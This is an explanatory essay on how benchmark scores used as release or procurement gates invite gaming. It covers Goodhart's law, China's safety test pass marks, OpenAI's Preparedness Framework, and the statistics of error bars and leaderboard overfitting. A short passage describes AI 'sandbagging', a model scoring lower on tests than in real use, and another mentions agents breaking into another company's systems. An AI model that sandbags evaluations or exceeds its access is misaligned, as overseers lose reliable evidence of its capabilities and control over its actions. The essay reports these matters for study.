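# Goodhart pressure when public benchmark scores become release or procurement criteria

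## What changes when a benchmark score becomes a requirement?

A benchmark is a published set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence models. Developers also consider benchmark scores when deciding whether to release a model, and organisations that buy AI systems consider them when choosing a supplier. Once a release or a sale depends on a score, the people who want it have a reason to raise the score in whatever way is easiest, even if the model gets no better at the work. This incentive is called Goodhart pressure, after Goodhart's law, a half-joking remark about monetary policy that the British economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975.

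Suppose a benefits agency wants to buy an assistant to draft letters that announce a new award, explain a reduced payment or ask claimants for money back. To compare suppliers, the agency collects 500 past cases as a test set and lists the facts that a correct letter must contain in each case. A draft that gets any of these facts wrong counts as an error. If the agency publishes the test set with the scoring rule, it has published a benchmark, and a public table ranking suppliers by score is a leaderboard. But those 500 cases are already settled, and the agency cares about the letters it will send next year, in whatever mix of routine renewals and difficult bereavement cases the year brings. The target distribution is this population of future cases, including how often each kind occurs.

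Moritz Hardt, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes benchmarking as a single trick in which researchers split the data into a training set and a test set, allow anything on the training set, and rank models on the test set. Statisticians advised locking the test set away, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet, where anyone could download them and test models on them repeatedly. The training set was at least known in older practice, which *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) describes as training a model from scratch on one portion of the data and testing it on the rest. Today's language models are trained on huge crawls of the web, so an outside evaluator usually cannot tell what data a model was trained on.

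### Two ways to write the same 5%

If the agency will tolerate errors in 5 letters out of 100, it can write that limit into a contract in two ways. In the notation used here, f is the assistant, x is a case file, and y is the set of facts a correct letter must state. L is 1 when the draft is wrong and 0 when it is right. D is the target distribution, S is the list of n test cases, and e is the permitted error rate, here 0.05.

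| | Distribution requirement | Fixed-test requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | E[L(f(x), y)] ≤ e, for (x, y) drawn at random from D | (1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) ≤ e, summed over the n cases in S |
| In words | The expected error on the letters the agency will need is at most 5% | The average error on the 500 listed cases is at most 5% |

The two look interchangeable because the average error on S is the usual estimate of the expected error on D. Apart from sampling error, this estimate is fair as long as S is a random sample from D and nobody built or chose the assistant with S in mind.

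Suppose that last condition no longer holds. A supplier writes a program that stores the 500 case files and a correct letter for each. When a file matches a stored one, the program returns the stored letter; otherwise it returns a blank page. Its error on S is zero, so it meets the fixed-test requirement perfectly. Its error on D is 1 − p, where p is the share of next year's files that match a stored file exactly. Files contain names, dates and amounts, so p is close to zero and nearly every letter the program produces next year is blank.

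Nobody would ship that program, but a milder version is harder to spot. An assistant might get 12% of new letters wrong but have the answers to 300 of the 500 test cases in its training data, a form of contamination. It gets all of those 300 right and about 12% of the other 200 wrong, so its expected test error is 24 out of 500, or 4.8%. It passes, and the agency then sends out more than twice as many wrong letters as it meant to allow.

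Even when suppliers are honest, benchmark scores can differ from performance in use. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) points out that a static benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, so a high score on it cannot show that a model will do well when the distribution shifts. If parliament changes the benefit rules in April, the 500 old cases will still test knowledge of the old rules.

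### Learning, ranking and deciding

How much this matters depends on how people use the score. An engineer at the supplier may run the 500 cases to learn where the errors are, find that most are in repayment letters, and fix those. The engineer would gain nothing by cheating on that test, because an inflated score would only hide the errors they were looking for.

Researchers also use benchmark scores to rank methods, and these rankings have held up better than critics might expect. Hardt reports that the order of models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, largely agrees with their order on ImageNet, the image benchmark behind the deep learning boom of the 2010s. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that resembles ImageNet only in size, and retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.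 Accuracies did not carry over, even between similar datasets. Hardt is less confident about rankings of language models, because a worse model may score higher if it was better prepared for the test, and because adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the top models.

A gate is a point at which someone uses a score to decide whether to release, buy, fund or restrict a model. The agency's "at most 5%" is a gate, and it depends on the absolute number, which according to Hardt is the part of a benchmark result that carries over least well to new settings. That would be a problem even if every supplier ignored the rule while building its product.

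Suppliers will respond to the requirement. Consider one whose assistant gets 35 of the 500 cases wrong, an error rate of 7%. The limit is 25, so it must get ten more letters right to qualify for the contract. Improving the assistant on benefits letters in general might take months, but improving it on ten known letters might take an afternoon. Before the requirement existed, that afternoon's work would have been a waste of time. A competitor already at 4% gains nothing under the requirement by reaching 3%, even though claimants would benefit.

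Benchmark scores have influenced large funding decisions for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a 1987 speech benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA showed that the leading AI systems did no better than simpler statistical methods, which helped cause a long funding shortage. Regulators' tests can also influence what developers do. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) gives the example of developers tuning classifiers to pass a demographic parity test, which compares how often different groups get a favourable decision, while the classifiers still discriminate through proxies.

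The buyer's own staff also have incentives. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry reposted on a central-banking blog, Goodhart observes that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they met it, and may hold back from acting when they notice someone manipulating the outcome. An official who chose the 5% rule and announced a successful purchase may be reluctant to look for memorised cases.

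A gate can still be useful if the easiest way to raise the score is to do the job better. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) aims for this by scoring code-review tools on whether developers act on their suggestions, so a cheat would have to change the behaviour of thousands of independent developers. Even so, *CodeReviewBench* advises against using the score as the sole criterion for a decision. The agency's published list of 500 cases is at the other extreme, because copying the answers takes almost no effort.

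### Where Goodhart's law comes from

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank asked him to find out whether the demand for money in Britain was predictable, meaning whether incomes and interest rates explained how much money people held. He and his colleague Andrew Crockett found a fairly stable relationship. The Bank then used the finding as one argument for scrapping its direct limits on bank lending, because if demand was stable, changes in interest rates could replace the limits.

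The new system began in 1971. Over the next two years, lending and broad money, a measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the equation predicted. Goodhart attributes much of the failure to the change of system. Banks could now compete for deposits, and they offered such good rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it again. The equation for narrow money, which was not the Bank's main measure, kept working. Goodhart noticed that equations of this kind also broke down in most other developed countries, and that the worst breakdown was almost always in the measure the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator.

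Goodhart turned the observation into a joke at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference and published the papers in 1976, lists his "Problems of Monetary Management" as the first reference to the law. In the reprint of that paper (Goodhart, 1984), he describes running the 1971 system as "troublesome and at times unhappy". In the usual wording of the law, a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it as a means of control. In his 1997 memoir, he puts it more bluntly, without the "tend to", and calls the law a jocular footnote.

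Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, formulated a similar law in the same decade. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*: the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell's law adds damage to the activity itself, while Goodhart's covers only the indicator's loss of reliability. Campbell's view of school tests also fits AI benchmarks rather well. He thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators while teachers aimed at general competence, but that they lost that value when the scores became the goal.

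The best-known version came later, in *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's paper on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is the most quotable of the three versions but the least careful. Goodhart had seen particular correlations fail after governments relied on them. Strathern's wording covers every measure and doesn't allow for one that gets only slightly worse, a possibility a buyer would want to know about.

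### Four ways for a score to come loose

Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who wants a goal G, cannot observe it, and so uses a metric M as a gate, admitting everything for which M is at least some threshold c. They distinguish four mechanisms by which G and M can diverge.

*Regressional* Goodhart needs no bad behaviour at all. The metric is the goal plus random noise, M = G + noise, so whoever selects high values of M also selects lucky noise. Add the assumptions that the noise averages zero, is independent of G, and that both follow a normal distribution, and the size of the effect follows. If the candidates' true accuracies have mean μ and variance V, and the noise has variance N, then for a candidate that scores m:

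expected true accuracy = μ + [V / (V + N)] · (m − μ)

expected overstatement = [N / (V + N)] · (m − μ)

The overstatement equals the noise's share of the total variance multiplied by the score's distance above the average. Suppose the suppliers' true accuracies average 88%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the agency tests each supplier on 100 cases. At around 90% accuracy, the random choice of cases adds noise with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The variance of true accuracy, V, is then 16 and the noise variance, N, is 9, so the noise's share is 9/25, or 0.36. A supplier that scores exactly 95% is 7 points above the average, so its score overstates its accuracy by about 2.5 points. The agency should therefore expect about 7.5 wrong letters in 100 from this supplier, even though it passed a 5% limit. With 500 cases, N falls to about 1.8 and the overstatement to about 0.7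 points.

That result depends on how the errors in the score are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that avoiding the severe form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the metric further damages the goal, requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal, meaning that very large errors must be rarer than very large differences in true quality. Cheating makes very large errors more common. Suppose one supplier in 50 has the test answers and scores above 99%. Using the figures for the 500-case test, fewer than one honest supplier in 200 would score that high. Roughly four out of five suppliers above 99% would then be cheats, so the agency would do better to pick a supplier that scored 96%.

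In the *extremal* variant, the metric tracks the goal over the ordinary range but stops tracking it at the far end. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Physics benchmarks seem to have reached that point. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists reviewed answers on six widely used benchmarks and found that most of the audited answers marked wrong reflected grading errors, incorrect reference solutions or ambiguous questions. After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on one benchmark and from 61.0% to 87.2% on another. Part of that rise may come from the removal of some questions, which means the original and corrected scores are not from identical tests. Still, a buyer who required 90% on the uncorrected versions would probably have been asking for a model that reproduced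 mistakes in the answer key.

*Causal* Goodhart begins when the regulator intervenes. Suppose the agency notices that its good letters nearly always state the deadline for an appeal, so it adds this to the score and instructs the assistant to include a deadline in every letter. The score goes up, but the explanations stay as muddled as before, because the deadlines had been a result of careful drafting, not a cause of it. Similarly, *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) describes how language models can learn to write "I may be wrong" while their confidence remains a poor guide to how often they are right.

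The *adversarial* variant involves a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant write the effect of an incentive as a sum in which the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric. A supplier that wanted revenue now wants revenue and a high M, but the sum does not include G. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which describes benchmarks as a marketing tool because they guide selection and deployment, cites Meta's 2025 Llama 4 models as an example. Yann LeCun, the company's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better numbers. By his account, a buyer would have received one model with scores that came from several.

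The four variants of Goodhart's law often occur together but need different fixes. Adding test cases reduces regressional error, and physicists can correct a bad answer key. But a supplier that already has the answers will still pass the longer, corrected test.

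## Where do benchmark scores already decide releases and purchases?

A supplier benefits most from having the test answers when the score alone decides the outcome. This happens with a binding threshold, where a rule sets a pass mark and nobody may release or sell a model that misses it. In other cases the score is a formal input, where a written procedure requires the people in charge to look at test results but leaves the decision to them. The weakest case is informal influence, when a buyer or an executive looks at public scores although no rule requires it.

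Binding thresholds seem to be rare. The clearest one is in China, where each company writes its own test rather than using a public benchmark.

### China's 90% pass mark

Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must file the service with the cyberspace authorities if it could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Digital Policy Alert counts 796 services that had completed this filing by 28 February 2026. The safety tests come from TC260, a national standards committee, which told companies in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024) to assess their service and submit the report when they file. A national standard with the same question banks and pass rates, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), took effect on 1 November 2025.

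Both documents list 31 risks, which range from incitement to subvert state power to age discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets. The company writes three banks of questions and draws a random sample from each:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
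| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A chatbot that refused everything would do very well on the first two tests, but it would fail the third bank, which contains ordinary questions about Chinese geography, customs or history.

Averaging across risks leaves a larger gap, because it can hide complete failure on one of them. For each of 17 political and discrimination risks, the standard requires at least 50 questions in the first bank and at least 20 in the refusal bank. Suppose a company writes banks of the minimum size, with the minimum number of questions on the promotion of terrorism. A chatbot that answers every one of those questions unsafely, but handles all the others correctly, gives safe answers to 97.5% of the first bank and refuses 96% of the refusal bank, so it passes both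 tests.

The written rules are less strict than the pass mark suggests. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued the standard as a recommended one, which is what the T in its number means. The 90% rate is in the main text, but the bank sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". Under the 2024 document, companies could do the assessment themselves if three responsible people signed it. A company that failed some provisions could still file a report concluding that it had "partially met" the requirements, with a plan to meet the rest.

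Press reports describe a stricter process. A *Wall Street Journal* article from July 2024, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, says that most generative models need the regulator's approval before release. It says the regulator told companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. Officials also do some of the testing. In another press report, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, an employee of a Hangzhou company says a special team from the regulator came to the office and carried out the audit in a conference room. Woo (2025), in *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, describes an ideological test that chatbots must pass before they go public. In practice, then, services that have to file must pass before release, though officials may be judging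 them on more than the published percentages.

Companies have responded as Goodhart's law would suggest. Specialised agencies now coach them for the test, according to TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarises a later *Wall Street Journal* report. Coaching isn't necessarily cheating, since a chatbot that practises on realistic questions may also behave better on new ones. The national standard even recommends that companies build a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, use it to improve the model and then test again. This practice bank is separate from the one for the official assessment, but the standard's test method does not tell companies to keep the same questions out of both. In the benefits agency example, the supplier would be writing both the 500 test cases and the practice questions.

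The filing also gives little information about the model a customer uses a year later. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* points out that the public registry lists model families, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry and most updates never appear. The national standard does call for companies to repeat their own assessment after important updates.

Outsiders rarely see safety test results. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only nine of those results were available by launch day. The article adds that companies may have tested privately. Buyers therefore usually can't tell whether a service scored just over 90% or reached 99%.

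Chinese authorities have started to build a safety benchmark for AI models, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). As a common test, it would make companies' results comparable, which tests written by the companies themselves cannot do. If its questions became public, every company could also practise on them.

### When a low score opens the gate

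A Chinese company wants a high score because it shows that the chatbot is safe. But when a test measures a dangerous ability, such as hacking, the developer has a reason to keep the score low, because a low score lets it release the model with fewer conditions.

OpenAI has used a public benchmark, SWE-bench, to inform release decisions. In SWE-bench, an AI agent receives a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and must repair the code. Hidden tests check that the repair works and breaks nothing else. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the benchmark as one of several evaluations for the "Medium" risk level in the Model Autonomy category of the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling models that could cause severe harm. OpenAI reasoned that a model able to do software engineering unaided is closer to being able to act on its own. The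 announcement gave no score at which a model would become a Medium risk, so SWE-bench was a formal input and not a binding threshold.

OpenAI worried that SWE-bench made models look weaker than they were. One task asked for a repair to a machine learning library, but the hidden test also required a warning message with exact wording that wasn't in the bug report. The company hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 tasks and discarded 68.3% of them based on the reviews. It used 500 of the remaining tasks to create SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, solved 33.2% of the tasks in the new set with the best available supporting software, compared with 16% in the original. Part of the rise came from the new set's larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

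An error in a benchmark can be harmless for one decision and dangerous for another. A score inflated by contamination misleads a customer who wants a model that codes well, but it makes a safety team more cautious. Faulty tasks that no model can pass lower the score, so the customer underrates the product and the safety team may overlook a dangerous ability. In 2024, OpenAI warned about both contamination and faulty tasks, and said that models trained on internet text had probably seen SWE-bench tasks.

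A developer that wants a low score can change the harness instead of the model. The harness is the prompts, tools, time limits and scoring code used to test the model. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, ranged from 2.7% with an early harness to 28.3% with a later one. A safety team that used the early harness would have measured about a tenth of the score that outsiders could soon get from the same model.

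Developers also use coding scores in advertising, where they want them to be high. This could keep a company honest, because reporting a much lower score in a risk assessment than in a launch announcement would look odd. But a company could use its best harness for the announcement and a weak one for the risk assessment, and few readers would notice. OpenAI did the reverse in this case by publishing a correction that doubled its own model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities, though the correction also made the product look better.

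OpenAI has stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified and has withdrawn its recommendation of the successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI still says in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that benchmark results inform its deployment and safety decisions, including those under the Preparedness Framework.

### How OpenAI turns test results into a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the rules, replaced Model Autonomy with narrower categories. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI defines a "High" and a "Critical" level for each area in words. In AI research, for example, a model reaches High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A coding score is evidence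 of whether a model has reached that level, but isn't enough to determine it.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. A model at the High level must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the Critical level must have them even during development. Test results are thus a formal input to a judgement that has binding effects, as long as the company keeps to its own rules.

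OpenAI says that its reports on capabilities and safeguards are similar to those in an Anthropic policy, and that a Meta framework helped shape its criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

Test results have placed OpenAI's models on both sides of its risk thresholds. When OpenAI launched o3 and o4-mini in 2025, it reported that the advisory group had reviewed their test results and concluded that neither model reached High in any category, so the framework did not require the High safeguards. The next year, preliminary test results for a model named Astra were so strong that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September 2026, the company confirmed that rating in *Path to Astra*, making Astra the first OpenAI model to receive it. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, had stayed at High. OpenAI said that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown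 security flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The rating meant that the model needed stronger safeguards before release, but it did not rule release out. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of a model at the Critical cyber level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the framework two weeks before the rating. A rewrite can make rules stricter as well as looser, and OpenAI had new evidence to consider, since its agents had broken into another company's systems that summer. Still, a company that sets its own release rules can change what an inconvenient score means, while a supplier facing the benefits agency cannot.

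A model might also lower its own score. One of the capabilities OpenAI studies is "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a test than it would in real use. OpenAI plans either to find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. The second option puts the burden of proof on the developer, because a doubtful low score no longer justifies release.

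Laws are beginning to cover these internal procedures. The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May explains how the company's practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

### Thresholds without numbers in the EU

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that decide who is eligible for public benefits, to test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the developer has set in advance. The Act does not specify numbers, but the thresholds have to suit the system's purpose. Lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so this requirement does not bind anybody yet.

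When it does apply, a developer will have to meet a threshold that it has largely chosen itself. The developer could set the limit at 2%, 5% or 10% wrong decisions, provided it can justify the choice. The wording also doesn't specify whether the limit is a fixed-test requirement or a distribution requirement.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models mention benchmarks explicitly. The Act places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based partly on benchmarks and other evaluations of its capabilities. Here too a high score can bring obligations, so a developer whose model is near the threshold has a reason to prefer a lower one. But scores are only one of the criteria for designation, and the presumption depends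 on the amount of computation used in training, which is harder to disguise than a test result.

### Governments as customers

Governments have been surprisingly cautious about relying on benchmarks when they buy AI. In March 2024 the US Office of Management and Budget, which sets spending rules for federal agencies, warned them in memorandum M-24-10 about overfitting to known test data. It advised them to make sure that suppliers with access to the test data were not training their systems on it. The office replaced that memorandum in April 2025 and, in the same month, issued M-25-22, on buying AI, which sets no minimum benchmark score. Neither does M-26-04, a December 2025 memorandum meant to keep ideological bias out of the language models that agencies buy. M-26-04 does have agencies ask for documents such as model cards, where developers usually publish their benchmark results. Those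 results may well influence the officials who read them, though only informally.

South Korea's government supports several teams that compete to build a national AI model, and eliminates some of them in successive rounds. In the first round, which ended in January 2026, benchmarks had the largest weight, at 40 points out of 100, compared with 35 for expert judgement and 25 for user ratings. A team could therefore make up for low user ratings with higher benchmark scores.

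Private companies can make a public score a contract condition, use it to shortlist suppliers, or ignore it, and most don't have to explain their choice to anyone. A public authority must explain its choice, treat people equally, and follow the law at every step. The benefits agency might therefore hope to find a public benchmark that covers its kind of work, so that it doesn't have to collect 500 cases.

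A public body that wants to use a benchmark to choose an AI agent probably won't find a suitable one. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) draws criteria from research on public administration and checks 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks against them. A suitable benchmark should use realistic tasks of a kind that public bodies perform, test a whole process in which later steps depend on earlier ones, and report both what the agent costs to run and whether it treats different groups fairly. None of the benchmarks met every criterion.

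The process criterion matters for an agency like this one. Researchers studying failures such as the Dutch benefits scandal have often found that people concentrated on the decision itself and neglected the steps before and after it. An assistant that writes excellent letters from a complete case file could still do harm if it opens the wrong file. Rystrøm and colleagues found only eight benchmarks that tested a process specific to the public sector, on subjects such as court administration, logistics and climate finance.

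Cost and fairness were the other big gap. About 20.7% of the papers reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and only one reported both. A supplier could therefore top a leaderboard with an assistant that costs ten times as much per letter, or that makes most of its mistakes in letters to people who write poor English, and the agency couldn't detect either problem from the published score.

A language model did the sorting, so the results call for some caution. Rystrøm and colleagues labelled 54 papers by hand and compared their labels with the model's. The labels agreed only weakly on whether a benchmark tests a process, with the model labelling benchmarks as doing so about three times as often as the humans did. The researchers argue that lenient labelling makes the lack of a complete benchmark more convincing. That holds for the process criterion, but the model's labels were stricter than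 the humans' on public-sector relevance, so it may have missed some relevant benchmarks. The main result still holds because the model matched the human labels well on cost and fairness, and if only one paper reports both, at most one could have met every criterion.

A benchmark that misses a criterion can still have value. Rystrøm and colleagues treat the list as a measure of how informative a score is for a public buyer, and they mention general tests of office work and of following a set format that could still be useful to one. A benchmark that met every criterion could still mislead the agency, because none of the criteria covers whether suppliers have already seen the questions.

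## What does a pass on a fixed test set prove?

Suppose the agency draws its 500 cases at random, hides them from every supplier and tests one assistant once. The assistant gets 475 letters right, exactly the 95% that the contract requires. Even without cheating or tuning, the result is partly luck, because another 500 cases would have given a slightly different score.

### One model and one fresh sample

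Let p be the share of all future cases that the assistant would get right. Each test case is then like the toss of a coin that comes up "right" with probability p. Over n cases, the score typically misses p by about one standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark that developers often quote, has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. For a model with 90% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198), or 2.1 percentage points. Scores roughly follow a normal distribution, so about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors, or 4.2 points, of the true accuracy. A published score of 90% is therefore consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 86% to 94%. The agency has more cases and a higher pass mark, so its margin is only 1.9 points. An assistant with a true error rate of 6% of letters would still meet the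 5% limit about one time in five.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against using the normal approximation on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, because it usually makes the error bars much too narrow. The problem is clearest with a perfect score. If a model gets 50 out of 50 right, the estimated standard error is zero, as if the model could never fail. But a model with a true accuracy of 94% would get all 50 right about once in 22 attempts.

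Hoeffding's inequality is more cautious, and it holds for any accuracy and any number of questions. If ε is the size of the miss, then:

P(|score − p| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives √(ln 40 / (2n)), which is 9.7 points for 198 questions. That is more than twice the 4.2 points calculated above, partly because the inequality must hold for models with 50% accuracy, whose scores vary the most. The resulting margin is wider than necessary for a single score, but the inequality extends easily to many models.

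Both calculations treat the questions as independent draws. Suppose the 500 letters went to 100 households, five to each, and the assistant tends to get all of a household's letters right or all of them wrong. The agency then has closer to 100 independent observations than 500, and its margin grows from 1.9 points to about 4.3. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which correct for such groups.

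Small gaps between suppliers can also be due to chance. *evalci* (2026) re-analyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. A buyer who always picks the top-ranked supplier may therefore be relying on a difference that is only noise.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

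An error bar only makes sense if the evaluator has decided what the score is meant to estimate. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) as AI 800-3. The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those. The agency's fixed-test requirement concerns benchmark accuracy, while its distribution requirement concerns something closer to generalized accuracy.

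Benchmark accuracy is uncertain too, because a language model may answer the same question differently on another run. Suppose a model always gets 80% of the GPQA-Diamond questions right and gets each of the others right half the time, for an average of 90%. The 95% margins, in percentage points, depend on how often the evaluator runs each question:

| Runs per question | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
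|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.8 |

Repeated runs average out random variation in the model's answers, but not the variation that comes from which 198 questions are in the benchmark. The usual formula gives the 4.2 in the first row. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that this formula is valid for generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy.

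Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without a clear difference in generalized accuracy. Suppose model A gets 178 of the 198 questions right, model B gets 172, and neither ever changes an answer. A will then beat B by six questions on every retest. The evidence that A is better on similar questions comes from the 26 that only one of the models got right, which split 16 to 10 in A's favour. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three.

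Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond and two broader benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They analysed the results with a generalized linear mixed model, a standard statistical technique that can estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. This method produced similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower margins, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

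The technique also showed differences that an average hides. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, word problems about a table of penguins and a test of logical fallacies. On the penguin problems, a model's answers to any one question were more consistent from run to run than on the fallacy test, and accuracy varied more between questions. The agency would want to know which pattern its assistant follows, because consistent errors affect the same kind of claimant every time, while intermittent errors are spread over many claimants.

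All of these margins assume that the questions resemble a random draw from the population of interest, and in most benchmarks they don't. Experts wrote the GPQA questions to be difficult, and OpenAI's reviewers rejected most of the candidate tasks for SWE-bench Verified. An error bar on such a score treats the questions as randomly drawn when they were not. The "similar questions" it covers are whatever else the same people would have written or kept, and few buyers need those answered. Yet Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measurement, observes that people almost never care about a benchmark's particular items and report the score because they expect it to generalise. The agency's random sample of past letters meets the assumption better than most benchmarks do, but it still represents past letters and not next year's.

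### Many models, one test

Now suppose that k models take the same test and nobody changes any of them in response to the scores. The chance that at least one score misses by more than ε is at most the sum of the separate chances, so Hoeffding's bound becomes 2k · exp(−2nε²). Setting this to 0.05 again gives the margin, in percentage points, that holds for all k scores at once:

| Questions | 1 model | 100 models | 1,000 models | 1,000,000 models |
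|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 9.7 | 14.5 | 16.4 | 21.0 |
| 500 | 6.1 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The margin grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models, so a large test set can be used to evaluate very many of them. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, calculated this for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers used as a test set. More than 257,000 models with 75.6% accuracy could be tested on those images, and with 95% probability every score would be within 1 percentage point of the model's true accuracy.

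That calculation requires developers to choose all the models before testing any of them, but they usually test a model, look at the score, change something and test again. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that this breaks the guarantee because the developer chose the second model after seeing the first one's score, so the test set is no longer a fresh sample for the second.

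*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject to show how much damage this can do. For a test of 1,000 yes/no questions with secret answers, the attacker fills in 100 answer files by tossing a coin, submits them all and notes the scores. Each file has a true accuracy of 50%, but luck spreads the scores around 500 with a standard deviation of about 16 and an average distance of 12.6 answers. If a file has fewer than 500 right answers, the attacker swaps every yes and no, so that 487 right answers become 513. All 100 files now do slightly better than chance on this test, with 51.3% right on average.

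The attacker then submits, for each question, the answer that appears in most of the files. Since each file is right with probability 0.513, the correct answer appears in 2.5 more files than the wrong one on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation is above zero about 60% of the time, so the combined file scores about 60%. On any new set of questions it would score 50%.

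Blum and Hardt's version of the attack discards the low-scoring files instead of reversing them. About 50 files are left to vote, and by the same arithmetic their combined answers would score about 57%. Either version beats submitting the luckiest single file, which would score about 54%. The gain over chance is roughly proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of files voting and n is the number of questions. With 1,000 files, reversing the low scorers, the score would reach about 79%. Rounding the published scores stops the attack only if the rounding error is larger than about 1/√n, or 3 points for 1,000 questions.

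A team that tries 100 small changes to a prompt and keeps whichever ones raise the score on a fixed test set is partly selecting for luck, probably without meaning to. Some of the changes it keeps will be real improvements, and others will raise the score only because they suit the particular questions in the test, which is called test-set overfitting.

### Telling developers less

One response is to forbid adaptation. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes the usual proposal as pre-registration, in which researchers specify the whole experiment before they begin. Developing a product that way would be hard.

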